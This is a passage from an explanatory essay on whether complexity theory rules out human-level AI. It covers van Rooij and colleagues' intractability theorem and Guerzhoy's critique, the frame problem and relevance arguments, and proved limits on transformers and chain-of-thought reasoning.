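| *s* | A situation, written as a string of 0s and 1s |
| *n* | The length of that string, which measures how complex the situations are |
| *K* | The longest program that Ingenia has room to store |
| *B* | All possible behaviours, also written as strings of 0s and 1s |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviours that humans might display in situation *s* |
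| δ(*n*) | The lowest acceptable probability that her method finds a good enough program |
| ε(*n*) | The smallest acceptable margin by which that program beats chance |

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and humans might display 50 of them in each situation. A program that picks at random does something human-like 5% of the time. If ε is 1%, Ingenia's program must do so at least 6% of the time. Both δ and ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, 1/*n*² is acceptable, but 1/2ⁿ is not.

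### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the theorem by reduction. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already believe has none. Perfect-vs-Chance has nothing to do with human thought, and van Rooij and colleagues call it "somewhat unnatural".

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives a size limit *k* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution. Each example consists of a string *x* of *n* bits and an answer *y*, which is 0 or 1. The solver also receives a promise that one of two cases holds:

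1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* always gives the right answer.
2. No program of size at most *k*, however slow, gives the right answer with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*ᶜ), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The solver has to determine which case holds. If *n* is 100 and *c* is 1/2, then 2^(*n*ᶜ) is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so in the second case no program is right more than about 50.1% of the time.

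In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver has to tell a perfect program from mere guessing without being given the program. If a perfect program exists, it is somewhere among all the programs of size at most *k*, and their number doubles with each extra bit. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that learning programs from examples is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues cite his work as showing that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

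This depends on the unproved assumption that no fast procedure can solve every problem in NP, even if it makes random choices and has a small chance of error. The assumption has to cover procedures of that kind because the reduction produces one. Computer scientists write the assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, and it implies that P and NP differ. Most specialists believe both claims, but *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) still treated the question of whether P and NP differ as open.

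Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, M. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string *x* as a situation and its answer *y* as the human-like behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so chance is 1/2. Set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run M many times on fresh examples and keep the program that each run produces.
3. Test every program on further examples and choose the most accurate.
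4. If that program is clearly better than chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second case holds.

In the first case, a perfect program exists, so each run of M has a probability of at least δ(*n*) of finding a program that beats chance by ε(*n*). Enough runs will almost certainly produce one. In the second case, no such program exists, so every program fails the test.

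For example, let *n* be 100 and let δ and ε both be 1/100. The probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A million test examples for each program are more than enough to distinguish an accuracy of 51% from one of 50.1%. As *n* grows, the number of runs and tests grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, so the procedure is fast if M is fast. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, then no such M can exist.

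### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that creating a human-like mind is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They do not conclude that thought is beyond computers. They accept that cognition may be computation and build their own theories on that idea.

Engineers finish training their systems in a limited time, so they must either use a fast procedure or stop a slow one early. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that neither approach can solve AI-by-Learning. They conclude that the resulting systems must deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best.

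They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they consider general enough to involve an unlimited range of situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly combine the models, they could quickly model the whole mind, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

They mainly argue against the claim by some AI companies that AGI is inevitable. They say nobody can claim that a search is bound to succeed in practice unless they have a fast procedure that provably finds the object if it exists. This is a reasonable demand of someone who claims certainty. But engineers often succeed without any guarantee in advance, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that they will fail.

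### The two meanings of *D*

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of the symbol *D*. It describes human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but it can be any distribution in the proof.

The change occurs in the first step of the reduction, where the examples given to M have no connection with people. M was supposed to learn human behaviour, and a method that does this well might still fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction disappears.

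The appendix to the paper avoids this problem by assuming that M learns "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can then go through. But M must then be able to learn any pattern for which a suitable program exists, and the theorem shows only that no fast method can do that. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already shown in 1984 that some functions are not learnable. Guerzhoy complains that the theorem is a result about learning in general, with a name that makes it sound like a result about AI.

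The difference also undermines the argument that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Removing errors from her data makes learning easier, so if she failed with perfect data, real engineers would fail too. But requiring her method to work for every possible *D* makes the task harder. A method that fails for some *D* may still work for the one that real engineers face.

Guerzhoy supports his objection with a *reductio ad absurdum*. Suppose we replace the human situations and behaviours that *D* describes with the pictures and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs. The proof stays the same, so it would follow that learning to classify these pictures is intractable. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

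The low standard in the definition leads to another absurd result. People say and do nothing in many situations. If this counts as a behaviour, a program that always does nothing will do what a human might do in all of them. A program that picks at random from a huge set of strings, most of them meaningless, will almost never do so. The inactive program therefore easily beats chance, and it can be written without any data. As long as human-like behaviours are a tiny fraction of *B*, AI-by-Learning is trivial for actual human behaviour, so the theorem cannot be true of it. Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher standard, but they claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low one.

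### Arbitrary patterns and learnable ones

A small example shows why it matters whether *D* can be anything. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no to each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits.

If the right answers follow no pattern, as when coin tosses decide them, the examples a learner has seen don't help it with the rest. It will be right about half the time on strings it has not seen, so to reach 99% accuracy it has to see about 98% of all the strings, or roughly 1,028,000. It needs about 21,000 to reach even 51%. With strings of 100 bits, 51% accuracy would require about 2.5 × 10²⁸ examples.

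The answers might instead follow a parity rule. Someone secretly chooses some of the 20 positions, and the answer is yes if an odd number of the chosen positions contain a 1. A shorter version with three positions shows how quickly a learner can find the rule:

- The answer for 100 is yes, so the first position counts.
- The answer for 110 is also yes, so the second position does not count.
- The answer for 011 is yes as well. The second position does not count, so the third must.

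These three examples determine the answers for all eight strings. With 20 positions, each example gives an equation with 20 unknowns, one for whether each position counts. Twenty independent equations are enough to find the rule, and 30 random examples will almost always provide them. A computer can solve the equations in a few thousand steps.

The learner can do this only because it assumes that the answers follow a parity rule. A method that assumes similar strings have similar answers would do badly, because changing any one of the chosen bits reverses the answer. But that method would learn many other patterns on which the parity learner fails.

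The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this point. For every rule that gives "yes" for an unseen string, another rule gives "no" for that string and agrees with the first everywhere else. So if all rules are equally likely, any method's answer for the unseen string is right half the time.

In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short program gives every answer, so the pattern is less disorderly than coin tosses and can be learned from far fewer examples. Suppose the program is at most 1,000 bits long. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of that length, and one that is wrong more than 1% of the time has a probability of less than 0.99⁷¹⁰⁰⁰ of being right on 71,000 random examples. Multiplying these two numbers shows that the chance of *any* such program passing the test is less than one in a hundred million. A program this short that fits all 71,000 examples is therefore almost certainly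 accurate, but nobody could check 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs one at a time. In this case Hirahara's result concerns the difficulty of finding the right program, not a shortage of examples.

A parity rule avoids this search because solving the equations gives the rule directly. However, if a tenth of the examples had the wrong answer, the equations would contradict one another, and nobody knows a fast method for finding the rule when the strings are long. Small differences in a problem can therefore decide whether it is easy or apparently intractable, so we have to study human behaviour to find out which it is.

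### Barriers to repairing the proof

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. He considers how someone might repair the proof and finds three barriers.

**Defining human behaviour.** Nobody has yet given the mathematical definition of human behaviour that a proof would need. A defender might say that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary, but Guerzhoy replies that it is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people see have regularities, so we can rule out many possible distributions in advance.

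Even a precise definition would create a problem for the proof. NP-hardness is a property of problems with infinitely many instances. If *D* is one particular distribution, and some short enough program behaves as *D* describes, then a method that ignores the data and prints that program completes the task immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method, but that is due to a lack of knowledge, not computing time. A proof that learning is intractable would need to cover a family of distributions, such as the behaviour of every possible person, and show that no fast method can learn them all.

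Part of human behaviour may be unlearnable because people can follow instructions, and so perhaps can carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues write that people are generally assumed to be able, in principle, to compute anything computable with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour would include the outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which are presumably unlearnable.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. If they write down the intermediate steps and the data include these notes, learning may become much easier. If the data leave the notes out, the problem may become unnatural. His example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once. Without the pad, neither a machine nor another human could learn to predict the encrypted messages, so the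 machine's failure would not show that it is less intelligent than a human.

People may also use only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the training data includes code for these algorithms, the learning problem is probably tractable. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has written code that produces human-like behaviour in general, or shown that anyone could. He concludes that a critic must identify something that is both unlearnable and interesting in its own right.

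**Accounting for inductive bias.** A learning method's assumptions, or inductive bias, may suit human behaviour, as those of convolutional networks suit photographs. Such a method could then succeed even if a blind search through all programs were hopeless. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right assumptions for human-level intelligence, but he knows of no proof that discovering them is mathematically impossible. Whether learning from experience works depends on what the universe is like, so a critic who says it will fail needs evidence about our universe as well as mathematics.

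### Evolution and the P versus NP problem

Guerzhoy's dilemma about evolution also challenges critics who argue from intractability. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or humans emerged through an exponentially unlikely event. An observation selection effect could explain why humans find such an event in their own past, but Guerzhoy thinks believing it happened is worse than doubting that P and NP differ. He cites a 2019 poll of specialists by the computer scientist William Gasarch as evidence that such doubt is only somewhat uncommon.

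Accepting that P equals NP means accepting that some algorithm would make it trivial to solve enormous sudoku puzzles, optimise global shipping routes, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Someone who finds both options unattractive has good reason to doubt the claim that led to them, which is that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language.

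Guerzhoy's dilemma is less of a problem for van Rooij and colleagues if they claim only that learning from examples of human behaviour is intractable, because evolution had no humans to imitate and so did not solve that problem. But they also claim that *creating* human-level systems is intractable, and they say their result allows Ingenia to use any means she likes. The dilemma does apply to that broader claim.

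His argument also has limits. In complexity theory, "tractable" describes how the computation a task requires grows with the task's size. Evolution produced one human species at one level of complexity, and a single success does not show how quickly the required computation grows. A third possibility is that nature used a quantum process, which it could in theory have done even if P and NP differ. Physicists and computer scientists suspect that such processes can quickly solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot.

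Children are a more direct challenge to the claim about learning, because they acquire human behaviour within a few years, partly by observing other people. Their brains evolved with built-in assumptions that help them learn it, but Ingenia may use any learning method, including one with the same assumptions. The comparison is not exact, because children also act and receive corrections, while Ingenia only collects examples. Still, anyone who thinks no method can learn human behaviour in a practical time has to explain why children are an exception.

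### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and colleagues had been circulating their paper as a preprint since 2023. In a Twitter thread introducing it, van Rooij emphasised that the AI systems people create "in the short-run" would be decoys.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They did not respond to Guerzhoy, although his critique had been available as a preprint for about a year and a half. The critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

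However, van Rooij and Guest softened some of their claims before publication. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. In the journal version, they wrote that AI systems "cannot realistically approximate" it in any reliable, domain-general way, meaning across all the kinds of task that people can do. In the preprint, they also ruled out any future tractable account of general human abilities, whether from machine learning or another source. In the journal version, they say only that there is no good reason to expect one. This claim is easier to defend because it is a judgement about the evidence rather than a claim of impossibility.

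For the part about other sources, van Rooij and Guest cite earlier work by Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), who applied complexity theory to the work of cognitive scientists. Rich, de Haan and colleagues modelled the problem of working out which mental processes could have produced a system's observed behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest take this work to show that generating theories of the mind is intractable. Such a result would limit scientists who try to explain intelligence, but engineers do not necessarily need an explanation to build something intelligent.

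Van Rooij and Guest could reply to Guerzhoy's ImageNet example that their theorem is not about narrow tasks such as classifying a fixed collection of photographs. In a footnote to the preprint, they accept that AI systems may mimic people on narrow, well-defined tasks and deny only that these systems can match people across all domains.

But no step of the proof uses the generality of human thought. The reduction works because *D* can be any distribution, and the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance are no more general than photographs. To use this reply, van Rooij and Guest would have to show that the generality of human thought makes it as hard to learn as an arbitrary program. People can apply what they know to an enormous range of new problems, but their responses may still have the kind of structure that makes learning possible.

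### What the theorem supports

If NP ⊄ BPP, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. In that case, there is no general guarantee that learning works to support the claim that enough data and computing power must eventually yield human-level intelligence, whatever the learning method assumes. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

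The theorem does not support their forecasts, even if one ignores the problem with *D*. It implies that the time needed eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but it does not give the time for any particular *n*. For example, a method that needs 2^(*n*/1000) steps is intractable by the usual definition. It needs only 1,024 steps when *n* is 10,000, but about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100,000. To show that training would outlast the sun, van Rooij and Guest would need to know how complex human situations are and how long the best method takes for situations that complex.

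Methods can also work well in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case. Computational Complexity observes that AI and other advances in computing have already provided most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. Van Rooij and colleagues would need a separate argument to show that human behaviour is more like encryption than like the problems on which these methods succeed.

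Their advice to cognitive scientists does not depend on the theorem. They oppose what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Van Rooij and Guest point out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain why tides occur. In the same way, a program could predict human behaviour without showing why people behave as they do. This would be true even if engineers could train such a program easily.

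## Can a machine work out what is relevant, or find new uses for things?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that machines could not learn human behaviour from examples in a practical amount of time. Other critics think a machine would fail at the more basic task of deciding what matters in a situation. People usually do this without noticing. Someone who takes a cup from a cupboard does not stop to check whether this has changed the date or the colour of the teapot.

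### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty in using logic to represent the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules, one for how painting an object changes its colour and one for how moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, they would need almost 100,000 such rules.

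A better solution is a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. If someone moves the object into a pot of paint, for example, the conclusion that its color stays the same has to be withdrawn. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers developed other logics that allow these exceptions, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

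Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, though Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers their objections only superficially related to the original one. A tea-making robot might store its knowledge as a long list of sentences. When it takes a cup from the cupboard, it has to update the cup's location. The room's temperature and the teapot's location have not changed, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot needs a way to tell which facts to reconsider.

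Checking everything soon becomes impractical. Suppose the robot knows a million facts and can check a million items a second. It can go through the facts one by one in a second. But to work out that the spoon has moved, it has to combine two facts, that the spoon was in the cup and that the cup moved. Checking every pair of facts would take nearly six days, and every set of three more than 5,000 years.

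Many programs avoid this by updating only the facts that the action directly concerns, so the robot would ignore the spoon. To do better, it would have to pick out the relevant facts, which depend on its task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that it can now reach the surface where the cup was.

### Fodor's argument from relevance

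The philosopher Jerry Fodor had been one of the most vigorous defenders of the theory that the mind is a computer. But in his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, he argued that the theory cannot explain "much of what's special about our kinds of minds" (quoted in Sutton 2001, *Review of Jerry Fodor, The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*). Fodor thought computation could probably explain specialised processes such as perception. He doubted that it could explain how people revise their beliefs and make plans, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. A computer that reasoned this way might have to search all its knowledge whenever it learned something new, which could take far too long.

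This is a conjecture, not a proof, although Guerzhoy cites a 1988 paper to support the claim that the frame problem is intractable in general.

A system can also draw on a huge store of information without examining all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which uses an index to find, in a fraction of a second, every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". But someone has to type in the two words, so the example does not show how a system could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

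The psychologist Steven Pinker replied to Fodor in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that a mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine, and that the practical limits of Turing machines are therefore irrelevant. A different architecture might be much faster on the problems people face. But a Turing machine can imitate any ordinary computer without an exponential slowdown, so if judging relevance were intractable in the strict sense, a different kind of ordinary computer would not make it tractable.

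Fodor's book also contains an argument that does not depend on how long a search would take. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) reconstruct it in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. According to the theory Fodor attacks, mental processes respond only to a thought's syntax, roughly which symbols it contains and how they are arranged. This thought has the same syntax in both plans, so Fodor concludes that the theory cannot explain why the thought complicates only one.

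Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating because Fodor's own definitions and assumptions make one of its premises false. The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that a fixed feature of a thought must complicate every plan by the same amount. A key has the same shape at every door, but it opens only some of them. Similarly, a program could compare the sentence "there will be no wind tomorrow" with each plan and find that it conflicts with only one.

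### Do people solve the problem?

If people do not solve the general problem either, a machine can match them without solving it. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need. Novice chess players, for example, can see the whole board but often miss what their moves will lead to. In *On Fodor's Problem* (2003), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that Fodor makes the problem look harder than it is by comparing individual thought to science. Scientists work together, use written records, and may take years to change their minds, while a person often has to think alone, without notes, in a few seconds.

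Fodor replied that appealing to human limits does not explain how people choose what to consider. A shortcut has to leave most things out, and we still need to explain how it leaves out the right ones. This is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, which is supposed to explain how people think. But engineers only need a system that makes good enough choices, and they might get one through training even if nobody could explain how it made them.

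### Dreyfus on rules and common sense

Dreyfus argued that common sense and skill do not consist of rules. If programmers write rules for which facts matter in each context, the program still has to recognise which context it is in. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". Critics of rule-based AI add that its successes came in narrow areas such as chess, where programmers knew in advance everything that could matter. Dreyfus thought people cope with new situations because they are familiar with how things behave.

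Chalmers replied in 2010 that an AI does not have to be a system of rules for manipulating symbols. If the brain relies on "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in a neural network, engineers might build a machine that uses them too. An ordinary computer can run a neural network by following rules for multiplying and adding numbers. None of these rules is about cups or spoons, and no programmer has to write down what matters in each context.

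Dreyfus's argument therefore counts against only one way of programming computers. He was impressed by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on brain dynamics, in which past experience shapes patterns of activity that classify possible responses. But switching to neural networks may not be enough, since some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for these networks too.

### New uses for a screwdriver

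Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can achieve full AGI, whether it uses written rules or a neural network. Their argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to someone with goals. A person can use a screwdriver to tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or the chassis of a tractor, and its corners can crack coconuts. In outline, the argument runs:

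1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the changing goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever uses it.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block can hold down paper does not reveal that it can crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm can derive only what follows from the categories that its designers or its training gave it.
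4. Therefore no algorithm can discover a genuinely new use.
5. Organisms do discover new uses. Caledonian crows, for example, solve complicated problems by improvising in several steps. Organisms can therefore do something that no algorithm can.

A machine could find some uses for an object even though nobody can list them all. The halting problem is similar. No program can list all the programs that run forever, but a program can easily recognise many of them, such as those that begin with a loop that has no exit. A machine might likewise find many uses for a screwdriver that its designers had not thought of, though, like people, it would not find them all.

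Step 3 is also doubtful. Each step of a computation follows from the program and its input, but the input can contain information that the designers did not have. For example, a robot could hit a coconut against every object in a room and record what happened. It would discover that the engine block cracks the coconut, even if it had no rule about hard, sharp corners.

Roli and colleagues discuss a similar robot and argue that it would have no way to determine which properties to look for or which of its random movements had been useful. If a solution took several unrelated steps, the robot would have no sign after each step that it was getting closer, so it would succeed only by luck.

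How serious this is depends on whether the robot can recognise progress. Suppose it can choose among 100 actions at each step and needs five particular actions in order. It may have to try 10 billion sequences if it cannot recognise progress, but it needs at most 500 attempts if it can tell after each step whether it chose correctly. People and crows also need some way of recognising promising steps, and Roli and colleagues do not prove that a machine could never learn to recognise them. Their reply is about what a machine can learn and how quickly it can search, so it does not show that finding new uses is uncomputable.

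They also consider the objection that neural networks discover patterns nobody programmed into them. They reply that the designers choose the data and the measure of success, so the network's categories are implicit from the start. They take the same view of Avida, a simulation of evolution in which some digital organisms became predators or parasites. They do not count this as a true novelty, though it might surprise an observer, because the simulation's rules already allowed it.

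By this standard, nothing a machine discovered could count as new, however useful it was. If the brain obeys physical laws, someone could dismiss human inventions in the same way, because those laws already allowed them. A test of human-level performance would instead check whether the machine could solve an unfamiliar problem.

### How organisms pick out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, apply similar reasoning to relevance in general. They distinguish a "small world", in which every problem is well defined, from a "large world", in which most problems are not. Algorithms work in small worlds, but organisms live in a large one, where they have to pick out the few features of their surroundings that matter before they can solve a problem. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization" and think that even bacteria do it.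 What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A microscopic paramecium has to drill through water as if it were thick syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness.

They give several reasons why no algorithm could fully reproduce this ability. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the features that do matter have no property in common. Choosing what to search through is itself a search, which requires another such choice, and so on without end. Shortcuts do not help, because the organism must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a suitable one.

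The endless series of choices is a problem only if each choice needs another calculation before it. Organisms avoid this, perhaps because evolution and experience have made them respond to some features more strongly than others. Training might do the same for a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars in which the brain runs many specialised processes at the same time and combines their relevant contributions, without a central judge of relevance. Nothing in this description rules out a computer that works similarly.

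Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They ask why anyone should expect to formalise the world completely when even mathematics cannot be completely formalised. But Gödel's theorems concern what formal systems can prove, and they do not imply that a machine will fail at everyday tasks.

### Bodies, needs and goals

Both papers argue that nothing can be relevant to a system that has no goals of its own. Organisms have such goals because they must constantly maintain and repair themselves to stay alive, so some things are good for them and others are bad. Machines have only the purposes that people give them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, concludes that artificial "agents" will never be true agents. Giving the machine a body would not change this, because a robot's control program is still an algorithm.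 Jaeger was still defending a fundamental difference of this kind between organisms and machines in a July 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired.

However, a machine may not need goals of its own to perform a task. If someone tells a robot to open a coconut, the robot has a standard for deciding what is relevant, even if it does not care about coconuts. People also do much of their work to meet goals that others have set.

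Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions depend partly on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in an informal LessWrong forum discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objected that a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, are this kind of history. Training can change how a system responds to the same input. But weights do not maintain or repair themselves, and Roli and colleagues think that an organism's goals come from its ability to maintain and repair itself.

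Roli and colleagues do not rule out every possible machine, since they leave open the possibility of robots made from living cells. But they reject the idea that a computer could emulate everything an organism does. Penrose proposed a physical process that computers might be unable to simulate, but Roli and colleagues do not. Jaeger and colleagues point out that physical processes generally do not happen in separate steps as computations do, but they do not develop this into an argument. They also accept that computers can imitate how organisms pick out what is relevant, though never completely. On Chalmers's definition, a good enough imitation would count as intelligence.

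Roli and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent by observing it, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more than its rivals, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This might be a good reason to think that organisms and machines work differently, but it does not show that machines would do worse at any particular task. Roli and colleagues allow that AI systems may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", but they would not call such systems AGI, partly because their definition requires a system to set its own goals.

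## Do the proved limits of language models hold for every machine?

Critics who argue from relevance or from new uses for objects want to rule out every algorithm, but they have no proof. Researchers have proved limits on language models, but a limit on one design need not apply to another. For example, an *n*-gram model, an older type of language model, chooses each word based only on a fixed number of words before it. Guerzhoy points out that such a model cannot add every pair of whole numbers, because if the numbers are long enough, some of the digits it needs are out of view. A short program that works through the digits from right to left does not have this problem.

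### How much a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, such as "walk" or "ed". To choose the next token, the transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention relates the tokens to one another. The transformer cannot run extra layers when a question is hard, so the amount of computation for each token depends only on the length of the text.

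Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured how many arithmetic operations a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used to process prompts. Every 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

They argue from this that some tasks are beyond language models:

1. For a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, a model performs about *N*²·*d* operations.
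2. Some tasks need more operations than that. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a large enough increase in the time allowed always makes more problems solvable.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
4. A model that receives such a task will therefore answer wrongly, or be right only by accident.

Sikka and Sikka state in their theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that needs *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. Hallucinating usually means producing false or nonsensical statements, but they also count answers that are right by accident.

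The third step is true of people and all computers. Sikka and Sikka misapply the first step. They compare the whole task with *N*²·*d* operations, but a model performs a new round of computation for every token it writes, so a longer answer involves more computation.

The theorem is too strong even for a single token. If *n* is smaller than *N*, then *n*³ can exceed *N*²·*d* only if *N* is larger than *d*. For the Llama model, *d* is 3,072, so the count does not rule out an *n*³-step task in a prompt of fewer than 3,072 tokens. One of the paper's main examples, matrix multiplication, also fails. The usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about *n*³ steps, but a prompt that writes out both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens. *N*²·*d* is therefore at least 4*n*⁴·*d*, which grows faster than *n*³.

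Another example is listing every string of *k* tokens from a vocabulary of *n*. There are *n*ᵏ such strings, too many for anyone to list when *k* is large. Sikka and Sikka say that a model cannot correctly work out the number of strings either, but calculating it takes only a few multiplications. For example, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of two.

### Checking answers

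Sikka and Sikka also argue that AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, cannot in general check each other's work. They give the example of a salesperson who claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

A faster way to check the claim is a standard method that reuses the lengths of partial routes. It needs roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities, which an ordinary computer can perform in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every large set of cities. But people and conventional software face this difficulty too. Many other tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do.

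In 2026, Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* presented the argument as a proof that agents cannot work, though it noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Vishal Sikka, a co-author and former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told *Wired* that there was "no way they can be reliable". But he also said that engineers can build components around language models that overcome the limits. According to the paper, several models working together can do more than one. The headline therefore overstates the paper's result, since most agents are not isolated language models and many can run programs.

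### What written steps add

A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes is added to its input, so it can use what it has already worked out.

Suppose a coin is under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 1 and 3. The coin moves to position 5, then 1, then 3. The swaps have to be combined in the right order, and the list can be any length. If a model writes down the coin's position after each swap, it needs only the last position and the next swap at each step. But if it has to answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. Under standard but unproved assumptions, no transformer can give the right answer this way for lists of every length.

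Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of steps it writes. The table gives their results for an input of length *n*, and a result for unlimited steps from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Steps written | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | They cannot simulate every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the coin |
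| About log *n* | They still cannot always tell whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points |
| About *n* | They can simulate every finite automaton |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | They can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists call tractable |
| No limit | They can simulate any Turing machine |

The first two rows depend on unproved assumptions like the one in the coin example. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states the general relation as

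TIME(*r*) ⊆ CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*² + *n*²),

leaving out some slowly growing factors on the right. TIME(*r*) contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *r* steps, and CoT(*r*) contains those that a transformer can solve by writing about *r* tokens. So a transformer can do anything a Turing machine does in *r* steps, if it writes about *r* tokens.

Researchers prove results like this by having the transformer write down what the Turing machine does at each step, including any symbol it writes on its tape and whether it moves left or right. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back for the symbol last written there.

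These proofs show that suitable settings exist for the network's adjustable numbers, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the network can calculate more precisely as the text gets longer, whereas a real model has fixed precision and a limit on the length of its text. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably too expensive. A real computer also falls short of an ideal Turing machine, because its memory is finite.

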